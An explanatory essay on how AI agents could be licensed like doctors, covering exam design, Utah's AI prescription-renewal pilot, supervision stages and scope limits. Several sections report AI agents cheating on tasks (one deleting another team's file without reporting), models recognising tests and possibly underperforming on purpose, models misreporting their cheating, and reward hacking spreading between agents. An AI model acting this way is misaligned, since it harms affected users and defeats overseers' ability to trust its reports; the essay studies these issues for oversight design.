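Suppose a developer has an agent that isn't good enough, and makes 20 variants of it, each with a 10% chance of passing the exam by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer then sells the variant that passed, which is probably no better than the other 19. Real variants of one model share many strengths and weaknesses, so their results are not fully independent and the true chance is lower, though still well above 10%.

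Something like this has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies that tested several variants this way could choose to publish only their best score.

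A limit of four attempts, the same limit doctors face, would cut the chance of a lucky pass in this example from 88% to 34%. The limit would have to apply to the underlying model and everything built from it. Otherwise, the developer could start again under another product name.

A longer examination would do more to prevent an agent from passing by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and an agent's true level is 75%. With 300 questions, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing on one attempt and almost a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. With 1,000 questions, those chances fall to about 0.01% and 0.2%. Examiners can ask an agent 1,000 questions in a day, which isn't possible with a surgeon, who needs eight hours for 300.

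Making an examination longer does not protect it against a developer who learns from each failure. If the examiner returns a detailed report, the developer can train the agent on exactly the topics it missed. We want medical students to study the topics they missed, because a student who revises kidney disease usually learns more about kidneys in general. A model trained this way may improve little on anything except the kinds of question it failed. Examiners could report only a pass or a fail and use new questions each time, but honest developers would then learn less about what to fix.

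### Software that can recognize a test

Most people behave better when an examiner is watching. A surgeon may be tidier on examination day, but she can't easily change her whole way of working, whereas software can be written to behave completely differently during a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the standard emissions test and run cleanly only during it.

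An AI model might behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5, although people did better. Recognizing a test doesn't affect the result unless the model also acts differently, and it may do so badly. According to the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether a model would deliberately underperform. The model tried to work out what the test was measuring, and in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong.

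A regulator shouldn't rely much on those wrong guesses, because a better model may guess right more often. The practical defense is to make tests hard to distinguish from real work, for example by sending an agent invented patients through the same system as its real ones. Evidence from an agent's supervised work with real patients avoids more of the problem, because there is no test to recognize.

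### Character and fitness

Pilots must be of good moral character to captain an airliner, and American states investigate the "character and fitness" of anyone who applies to practice law. The applicant lists past jobs, debts, arrests and disciplinary findings, and the examiners check the list. They are again extrapolating, reasoning that someone who stole from an employer is more likely to steal from a client.

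The closest thing to this for AI agents is measuring how often they cheat, which means passing a check without properly doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, publishes these rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts agents through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

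| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself. Differences between neighboring models may be partly chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and a licensing authority could reasonably refuse an agent near the bottom of this table whatever its medical score. Choosing a pass mark near the top is harder. Even a small rate of cheating adds up over thousands of tasks, but scenarios built to tempt an agent probably produce more cheating than ordinary work does.

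Lawyers' character reviews start with what the applicant discloses, which would work poorly for AI agents. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs each. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. An examiner therefore needs the full record of what an agent did, and can't rely on the agent's own account.

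The larger difficulty is that an agent's honesty may depend on its circumstances even more than a person's does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Teammates also influence whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

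The prescription agent's solo score would therefore tell too little to a clinic that runs it alongside a billing agent and a scheduling agent. The examiner would have to test the agents together, include some tasks that have no honest solution, and check whether the prescription agent reports that it can't finish them. The clinic can also make cheating harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the agents' working environment cut the cheating rate by 88% without hurting task performance. An examiner who passes an agent on character would need to write those protections into the license, because the result may not hold at a clinic that leaves them out.

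## Supervised practice before independent work

A medical graduate who has passed her licensing examinations still can't operate alone. As a surgical resident, she first watches a gallbladder removal, then does part of one with a senior surgeon standing opposite, and later does the whole operation while the senior surgeon is elsewhere in the building. She advances faster on some tasks than others, and may repair hernias almost unaided in the same month that she only holds instruments at a liver operation.

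Medical educators call a task that supervisors hand over in this way an entrustable professional activity, an idea the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. It is real work, such as looking after a patient with appendicitis, that a trainee may do alone once her supervisors trust her with it. Nica and colleagues describe such activities as a way to turn evidence of competence into a decision about how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular responsibility.

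The judgment depends on how well supervisors can see the work. Nica and colleagues warn that assessors differ from one another, see only part of what a trainee does, and may be biased. In the hospitalist study by Gray and colleagues, examination scores predicted patients' deaths but supervisors' ratings did not. Supervisors therefore have reason to record what happened in particular cases as well as their general impression of the trainee.

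### From silent running to spot checks

An agent could earn independence by similar steps. For the agent that renews blood-pressure prescriptions, they might be:

1. Silent running. The agent reads the same records as the clinic's doctors and writes down what it would do, but nobody acts on it. Researchers then compare its decisions with the doctors'.
2. Approval of every action. The agent deals with the patient and prepares the renewal, and a doctor approves it before the pharmacy receives it.
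3. Review afterward. The renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor checks it soon after.
4. Spot checks. Doctors review only a sample.

Silent running puts no patient at risk, and a developer can also do it on old records. But the agent can't question anyone, so this stage doesn't test the conversation with the patient, which is where the chatbots that Bean and colleagues studied did badly. Requiring a doctor to approve every action tests the conversation and still lets the doctor stop a mistake. Once doctors review actions afterward instead, some mistakes will reach patients. A day's delay in stopping a cholesterol drug probably does little harm, but a day may be too long if the drug is a blood thinner and the patient has started bleeding.

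A clinic could therefore keep one agent at several stages of supervision at once, with spot checks for cholesterol drugs and a doctor's approval for every blood thinner. This would be closer to how hospitals treat residents than promoting the agent for all tasks at once.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is trying three of these four stages on real patients. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive certain rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The office's contract with Doctronic, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025. The service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription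 renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January.

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules, including the ban on unlicensed practice, against renewals that follow the agreed procedure, but it does not license the software. It makes a similar promise to clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber and never deal with the patient. The waiver lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

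The software may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure pills, statins for cholesterol, diabetes tablets, antidepressants and birth control. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

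A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks whether the drug is working and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026) reports a price of $4 per renewal.

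| Stage | Closest stage of a residency | Utah's agreement with Doctronic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | Watching | No such phase |
| Approval of every action | Operating with the supervisor present | Phase 1, the first 250 patients |
| Review afterward | Operating with the supervisor nearby | Phase 2, the next 1,000 patients |
| Spot checks | Working alone, subject to audit | Phase 3, 5–10% of renewals each month |

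Instead of silent running, Doctronic's application cited a study of its AI on 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study is weak evidence about renewing long-term drugs because it covered urgent care and Doctronic's founders were among the researchers.

Other accounts give quotas that differ from the agreement's. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would make the first phase much larger. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase that checks 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the agreement requires.

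The agreement also sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase, though it lists what Doctronic must measure in each one, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. This supports Bressman's complaint that companies in Utah deploy first and promise to study performance later. A residency can manage without a numerical threshold because the program director has watched many trainees and personally signs off on the decision. Nobody has comparable experience with agents, so the state would do better to set the threshold before it sees the results.

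### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When it passed a case on, physicians thought this was right 69% of the time and too cautious the other 31%.

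A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. This count is generous because the second physician saw only the disagreements, so the figure could not have fallen. A stricter check would also send a second physician some of the cases that the first had approved. Still, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements, which suggests that doctors differ on many of these cases. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials say that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

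The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare points out that the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

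Doctronic and the state reacted differently to the AI's caution. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called caution welcome in a new system and said the office was not rushing to reduce it. The state's position is safer. An unnecessary referral takes some of a patient's time, and a system tuned to approve more is a new configuration, for which the earlier results are weaker evidence.

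Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Newsweek, November 4) that a licensed practitioner still authorized every request, so the pilot was still in its first phase nearly a year after launch. The original 12 months, counted from the signatures, had already run out, so the state has presumably granted the extension or counted from a later date.

Utah has approved other pilots. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports on three that could eventually run without human review. One of them issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The slides include a request for the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. They also list possible long-term models for regulating medical AI, one of which combines FDA-evaluated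 training with a state-monitored "digital residency."

### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The members' main argument was that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. They warned that without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

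The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the AI had to make the same checks the board described. The department also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting.

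Physician review is a good argument against an immediate suspension, since patients in Phase 1 have a doctor's approval as well as the AI's, but it does little to answer the board's deeper objection, which would apply fully once that approval stopped. The board was also right that it should have heard about the pilot earlier. It has spent decades deciding when doctors are ready to work alone and could have helped set the missing pass mark. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

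In its memorandum of May 6, the policy office responded to a related criticism, that the AI has access to a list of the drugs a patient has collected but usually not to her full medical record. The office replied that doctors often renew prescriptions with little review and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. It argued that requiring the full record would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services and shut out many patients who have no regular doctor. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it note the reason if they refuse.

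The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and the office acknowledges in the memorandum that it is limited, because the pilot treats long-term illness, where a patient's full record matters most. But the office relied heavily on the claim that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which the record matters most. Earlier in the same memorandum, it had said that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and the list includes both metformin and statins.

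It did respond to the board's worries about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and, before each renewal, asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician, and a physician would have to see the patient at about day 90. According to the later slides, the state had removed one drug from the list.

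### How many cases without a serious error are enough?

If an agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate.

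The last column of the table applies that limit to an agent that handles 2,000 renewals a day.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate not ruled out | Serious errors per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 (Utah's Phase 1) | 1.2% | 24 |
| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | about 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 every five days |

So even if the agent made no serious errors in the first phase in Utah, its true error rate could still be higher than any clinic should accept. The true rate might well be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show it. A single serious error raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, and the agent would then need about 47,000 cases to get below 1 in 10,000.

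People don't meet this standard either. A surgical resident has to log 850 operations, and even if all of them went perfectly, they would rule out only error rates above about 0.35%. Hospitals accept this because they can extrapolate more safely from a resident's other abilities than from an agent's.

The rule also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. If only ten of the 250 patients took a blood thinner, ten cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 26% for that drug. It therefore matters whether Utah reviews the first 250 patients overall or the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The second plan would support the 1.2% limit separately for each class.

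Spot checks are even worse at finding rare errors. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, they will see, on average, only one in 20 serious errors. The clinic could catch more with the same number of reviews by checking more renewals for riskier drugs and fewer for vitamin D tablets.

### Evidence from many copies at once

A doctor who renewed 20 prescriptions every working day would take about six years to reach 30,000, while an agent handling 2,000 a day would take 15 days. Renewals by every copy of the same agent configuration count toward one total, whereas one doctor's clean record is little evidence of how another doctor will perform.

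Reviewing 30,000 cases at three minutes each would still take 1,500 hours, or a little under four weeks for ten full-time physicians. That is a modest amount of work for evidence that would apply to every clinic with the same configuration and similar patients. Some harm might not appear until after the cases are collected, though. A drug that slowly damages a patient's kidneys may look fine for months, so a regulator should also follow some of the early patients for much longer than it takes to collect the cases.

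Utah's experience suggests that copying isn't the limiting factor yet. If Phase 1 really ends after 250 patients, either few people have used the service or the state wants more evidence than the agreement requires.

### A two-year provisional license

The Cicero Institute's bill would build supervised practice into a two-year provisional license. During that time, the state could limit where the service operates, how many patients it takes and which conditions it treats, and could require physicians to review a set number of cases before it works without them. These restrictions are sensible and close to what a residency imposes, but the bill doesn't require the state to use them. A service would even receive a short provisional license automatically if the state missed its deadline for a decision.

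The bill then makes a large exception for consenting patients with a high need. If a licensed physician refers them or attests to the need, the limits on place, patient numbers or sites would not apply. These patients include people who live in areas with a shortage of health professionals, have a severe illness or several chronic ones, are dying, or can't see a suitable clinician in reasonable time.

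The reason for the exception is humane, because these patients have the most to gain from a new service and the least time to wait for one. But according to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A cap of 500 patients could mean little if a large share of residents qualified to be treated outside it. The exception also reverses the order of a residency, in which trainees start with the simpler patients. A careful regulator would rely on the limits on conditions and the requirements for physician review, which the exception leaves in place.

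To graduate, a licensee must meet the state's published safety benchmarks and match a reasonably prudent human provider. It can apply to graduate early if it has "clearly demonstrated" both. Early graduation makes more sense for software than for a doctor, because a heavily used agent may see more patients in a month than a lightly used one does in two years. The bill would be better if it also set a minimum number of reviewed cases. The human standard will be hard to apply because hardly anyone checks doctors' accuracy, as is the case in eye screening.

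### California's permits for driverless cars

California has for years used a staged permit system for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which lets the public use the cars. Companies that want to charge passengers also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

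The first permit resembles Utah's Phase 1, except that the safety driver has to watch the car and take over when something goes wrong, rather than approve each action in advance. A doctor can take an hour to approve a prescription, but a car moving at 40 miles an hour can't wait for approval. A supervisor can approve every action only when the work can pause, which is true of most prescribing and legal drafting but not of surgery or flying.

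Mistakes show up sooner in driving. A collision is obvious, and California requires companies to report it, while a bad renewal may look like an ordinary illness weeks later. Rare harms are still hard to rule out. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill people less often than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is another application of the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

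Regulators therefore have to learn from smaller failures, such as minor crashes and moments when the safety driver takes over. The people running a prescribing pilot program could do the same with missed questions and wrong quantities, which are more common than serious harm and often have the same causes.

### Supervisors who rarely see a mistake

All of these calculations assume that the supervisor notices the errors. Errors get harder to notice as the agent improves, because they become rarer. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, a doctor who reviews 100 a day will come across a mistake about once every two working weeks and will be approving correct renewals the rest of the time.

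People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They were not professional screeners and the task was artificial, but a physician reviewing a long queue of mostly correct renewals faces a similar problem.

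Automation bias can also lead an expert to the wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the rating was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the ratings wrong unusually often, in 12 of 40 mammograms, so the radiologists had more chances to become suspicious than a supervisor of a good agent would have.

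In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

The Utah reviewers asked for more information in 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything. It is less clear that they would have caught a rare and serious error. If supervisors notice only a fraction *s* of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* apparently clean cases becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). For 250 such cases, the limit is 1.7% if supervisors catch 70% of errors and 2.4% if they catch 50%.

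A regulator can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Airport security already does this by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Nica and colleagues propose a similar test for doctors' examinations, in which a candidate would work through a case alone and then again with an AI recommendation that contains a serious error. They stress that nobody has yet validated the method for such examinations. In a prescribing pilot, the state could add invented patients to the review queue, some with a dangerous interaction that the AI appears to have missed. A reviewer who approved too many of these dangerous prescriptions would need a shorter queue or reassignment. The state could also have some reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which takes longer but keeps their judgment independent.

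Neither method catches mistakes caused by a question the AI failed to ask. Utah's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient never mentioned her new painkiller, her renewal would look simple to both the AI and the physician. A supervisor would have to phone a sample of patients and take their histories again to find such omissions.

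## Limits on scope of practice

Some cases should never reach an agent, however carefully supervisors review its work. For people, several layers of rules keep such cases away.

State statutes set the outermost limit. A doctor's license covers the whole of medicine, but the law spells out what optometrists, pharmacists and nurse practitioners may do, and the lists differ between states. Optometrists can legally perform certain laser eye procedures in some states but not in others. A doctor's specialty narrows her work further, mostly through training, reputation and insurance. A psychiatrist's license allows her to remove an appendix, but she would struggle to find an insurer to cover her. Hospital privileges then limit which procedures a doctor may perform at a particular hospital. Finally, she must refer any patient whose case is beyond her competence to someone better qualified, and a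 court may find her negligent if she doesn't.

In daily practice, the duty to refer keeps doctors within their scope more than the other limits do, because those are too general to distinguish between individual patients. A family doctor's license and privileges both let her treat headaches, but she has to suspect for herself when a headache is a bleed in the brain and refer that patient.

Doctors aren't especially good at judging when they are likely to be wrong. Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 physicians two easier cases and two harder ones. The physicians got 55% of the easier diagnoses right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Medicine copes partly because a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient's family may notice a mistake. An agent that renews prescriptions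 through an app has fewer people around to catch its mistakes.

### Whether an agent can tell that a case is beyond it

Language models have also done badly at recognizing what they don't know. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on medical multiple-choice questions, some of which had no correct option, and the models often answered those confidently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions that nobody could answer properly, such as those missing a necessary fact. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

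Newer models may do much better. But the result for reasoning training shows that a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at recognizing the ones it can't solve, so a licensing examination would have to measure both abilities.

Utah's results from May give a rough estimate of how often an agent at work refers the cases it should. The reviewing physicians judged that about 26 of every 100 renewal requests needed a doctor's attention. Doctronic's AI referred about 19 of those 26, or roughly three-quarters, and recommended approving the rest. If we count only the renewals that a second physician also questioned, the share it referred rises to about 90%. The state rated the early disagreements as minor to moderate risks, so the sample probably contained few emergencies, if any. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often the AI would recognize an emergency.

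### Five ways to write a limit

A regulator can limit an agent by task, condition, patient group, place or degree of autonomy. These limits differ in how much the software must determine before it can comply with them.

| Limit | Example for the prescription agent | What the software has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Renew prescriptions but never start a drug | Whether pharmacy records show an earlier prescription |
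| Condition | Treat only uncomplicated high blood pressure | Whether the patient has complications |
| Patient group | Adults under 80 who are not pregnant | Age, from an identity document; pregnancy, from the patient |
| Place | One clinic, or residents of one state | The patient's clinic or address |
| Autonomy | A doctor approves every order for a blood thinner | Which drug the order is for |

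Only the limit by condition requires something close to a diagnosis, and it is also the most important limit when a patient is sicker than she seems.

Real programs combine several kinds of limits. The Utah Department of Commerce lists five situations in which software from Legion, a company that renews prescriptions with AI in Utah, must hand over to a clinician immediately: suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, and a patient's request for a human. The last is easy to implement, and it is useful because it lets a worried patient reach a clinician even when the software has detected no problem.

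Each added limit also reduces the share of patient requests the agent can handle. If five limits each independently exclude 10% of requests, the agent can handle only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of them, and the other 41% go back to the clinic's doctors.

### The Cicero grid

The August version of the Cicero Institute's bill combines autonomy with condition. It defines four operational roles:

- Informational AI supplies information without suggesting a clinical action.
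- Advisory AI suggests diagnoses or treatments, and a clinician or the patient decides what to do.
- Supervised autonomous AI carries out a diagnosis or treatment while a licensed human can intervene.
- Fully autonomous AI does the same without needing a human for each case.

The bill then considers the role together with the patient's condition. A chronic condition needs continuing care, and a non-critical one can wait without serious harm. A critical condition threatens death or irreversible harm without prompt treatment, and a time-sensitive one worsens rapidly with delay. Each license carries a "modifier" from L1 to L3. Makers of exempt software can also volunteer for a license, marked L0, so that they can bill for the software separately.

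| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 | L2 | L3 |

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to renew his lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. When the agent asks about side effects, he types that his lip has been puffy since breakfast. Lisinopril occasionally causes angioedema, swelling that can spread to the throat and close the airway. The agent should refuse the renewal, tell him to stop taking the drug and send him to emergency care.

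His request starts in the chronic row and moves to the critical row when he mentions his lip. If the software is purely advisory, it was exempt before he mentioned his lip but probably needs an L1 license afterward. The bill's safe harbor for advisory software doesn't apply if people reasonably rely on the software in place of a professional's judgment, and he is alone in his kitchen with nothing else to rely on.

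A supervised agent needs an L2 license both before and after the patient mentions his lip, and a fully autonomous agent needs L3 in both cases. So the emergency doesn't change the license required for the agents that can do the most harm. The grid mostly determines which agents need a license, and the limits that would stop a renewal agent from treating angioedema have to come from elsewhere.

Under the bill, the patient's presentation and the information "reasonably available at the time" also determine his condition, whatever the later diagnosis. This is fair, and courts judge doctors in much the same way. But it could reward an agent for asking too little. If the agent never asks about swelling and the man never mentions it, the company can argue that the case looked routine. A regulator could prevent this by listing questions the agent must ask and counting the answers as available whether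 or not it asked.

### "Universal practice authority"

The bill does have a rule about what a licensed agent may do, which it calls "universal practice authority". An act is within scope if it meets three conditions:

1. Neither the bill nor the license's class and modifier prohibits it.
2. It fits the model's validated specifications, training data and intended use, as the company submitted them to the state.
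3. It meets the standard of care expected of a reasonable and prudent human provider in the same specialty.

Whether the agent may treat the man with the swollen lip depends mainly on the second condition. If the company described its agent as renewing blood-pressure drugs for stable adults, treating angioedema is out of scope. If it described the agent as providing primary care, treating him may be in scope, and the only remaining limit is the standard of care, which a regulator usually judges after the harm. The company therefore sets much of its agent's scope itself. The reference to training data hardly narrows that scope, because developers train general-purpose models on text about almost every disease.

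Tying scope to validated performance is still a good idea. Disputes over what nurses or optometrists may do are often about incomes as well as safety, and evidence is a better way to settle them. But the bill doesn't say how much evidence each function needs. Any limits the state sets for the provisional period end with it, and the company can then get a full license that the bill calls "unrestricted". Any general rule that materially narrowed scope would need a two-thirds vote of the advisory board. A safer bill would have the state write the permitted tasks into the full license too.

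### Roads, speeds and weather

Self-driving cars have a more developed scope limit called the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car's system may drive, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. In 2023, for example, California permitted Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot only on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour.

A car can check most of these conditions without being good at driving, using a satellite receiver for its location, a speedometer for its speed, and a clock to tell whether it is still day. An agent can't so easily check a limit on which medical conditions it may treat, because it has to do some of the diagnosing to find out whether the patient is outside its domain. If it is limited to "uncomplicated cases", it may not discover a complication until it has begun assessing the patient.

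Regulators can borrow the method by choosing conditions that software can check, such as the drug, the dose, the date of the last clinic visit or a home blood-pressure reading. They could require the agent to stop handling a case if a reading is above 180 over 120, whatever else the patient said. The man with the swollen lip might pass all these checks, though, so the agent would also need to ask a fixed question about swelling of the face, lips or tongue.

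Vehicle designers also plan for when a car reaches the edge of the domain. If Drive Pilot asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it stops the car with the hazard lights on. An agent needs a similar fallback, and a badly written limit could forbid it. An agent told never to deal with emergencies might not tell the man to call an ambulance. The rule should forbid an agent only from treating an emergency, and still let it recognize one, tell the patient and alert a clinician.

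### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a cap on how independently an agent may act. They treat autonomy as a choice that designers make, separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent might still have to ask before every step. Their five levels depend on the role left to the user. With a doctor as the user, the prescription agent might work like this:

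1. Operator: the doctor handles the renewal and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of the record.
2. Collaborator: they divide the work, and the doctor can take over any part.
3. Consultant: the agent does the work but asks the doctor's advice along the way.
4. Approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the doctor can read the logs and switch the agent off.

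An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level of autonomy at which one configuration of an agent may work in one environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it if the agent's tools or environment changed.

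Cicero's bill is vague about how much control the human must have. Its L2 modifier covers agents under a human who "retains intervening ability", which describes a doctor who approves every order and arguably also one who can only switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues would put those two arrangements at levels 4 and 5.

Their proposal would need to change for medicine because it defines the user as whoever makes the request. At a clinic, that is often the patient, and letting patients approve their own renewals is no safeguard. A medical certificate would have to require a clinician's approval.

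Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. A regulator can settle this in advance for prescriptions by requiring approval of every order, or only of those for certain drugs. Such a rule is harder to write for conversations, where a level 4 agent might decide that a puffy lip isn't worth mentioning.

### Limits in software and limits in instructions

A clinic that doesn't want its agent to prescribe opioids could write "never prescribe opioids" in the agent's instructions. The model would usually comply, but it might misapply the rule, or a patient's messages might lead it to break the rule. The clinic could instead give the agent a pharmacy connection that accepts orders only for drugs on a list that excludes opioids, so an order for oxycodone would fail even if the model placed it.

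Software can enforce limits on drugs, doses, quantities, patients' ages and the number of patients, and it can hold every order for a blood thinner until a doctor signs it. Cicero's bill bars licensed agents from prescribing controlled substances, and pharmacies could enforce that by rejecting any such order from an AI provider.

Enforcement is weaker when a limit depends on the patient's own words. A program can block the renewal if the man ticks "yes" beside a question about swelling. If he types "my lip's a bit fat today", a model has to interpret that as a "yes" first, and the block is only as reliable as the model's interpretation. Tick boxes avoid this problem but miss anything the questions leave out, so the agent should probably use both tick boxes and free text.

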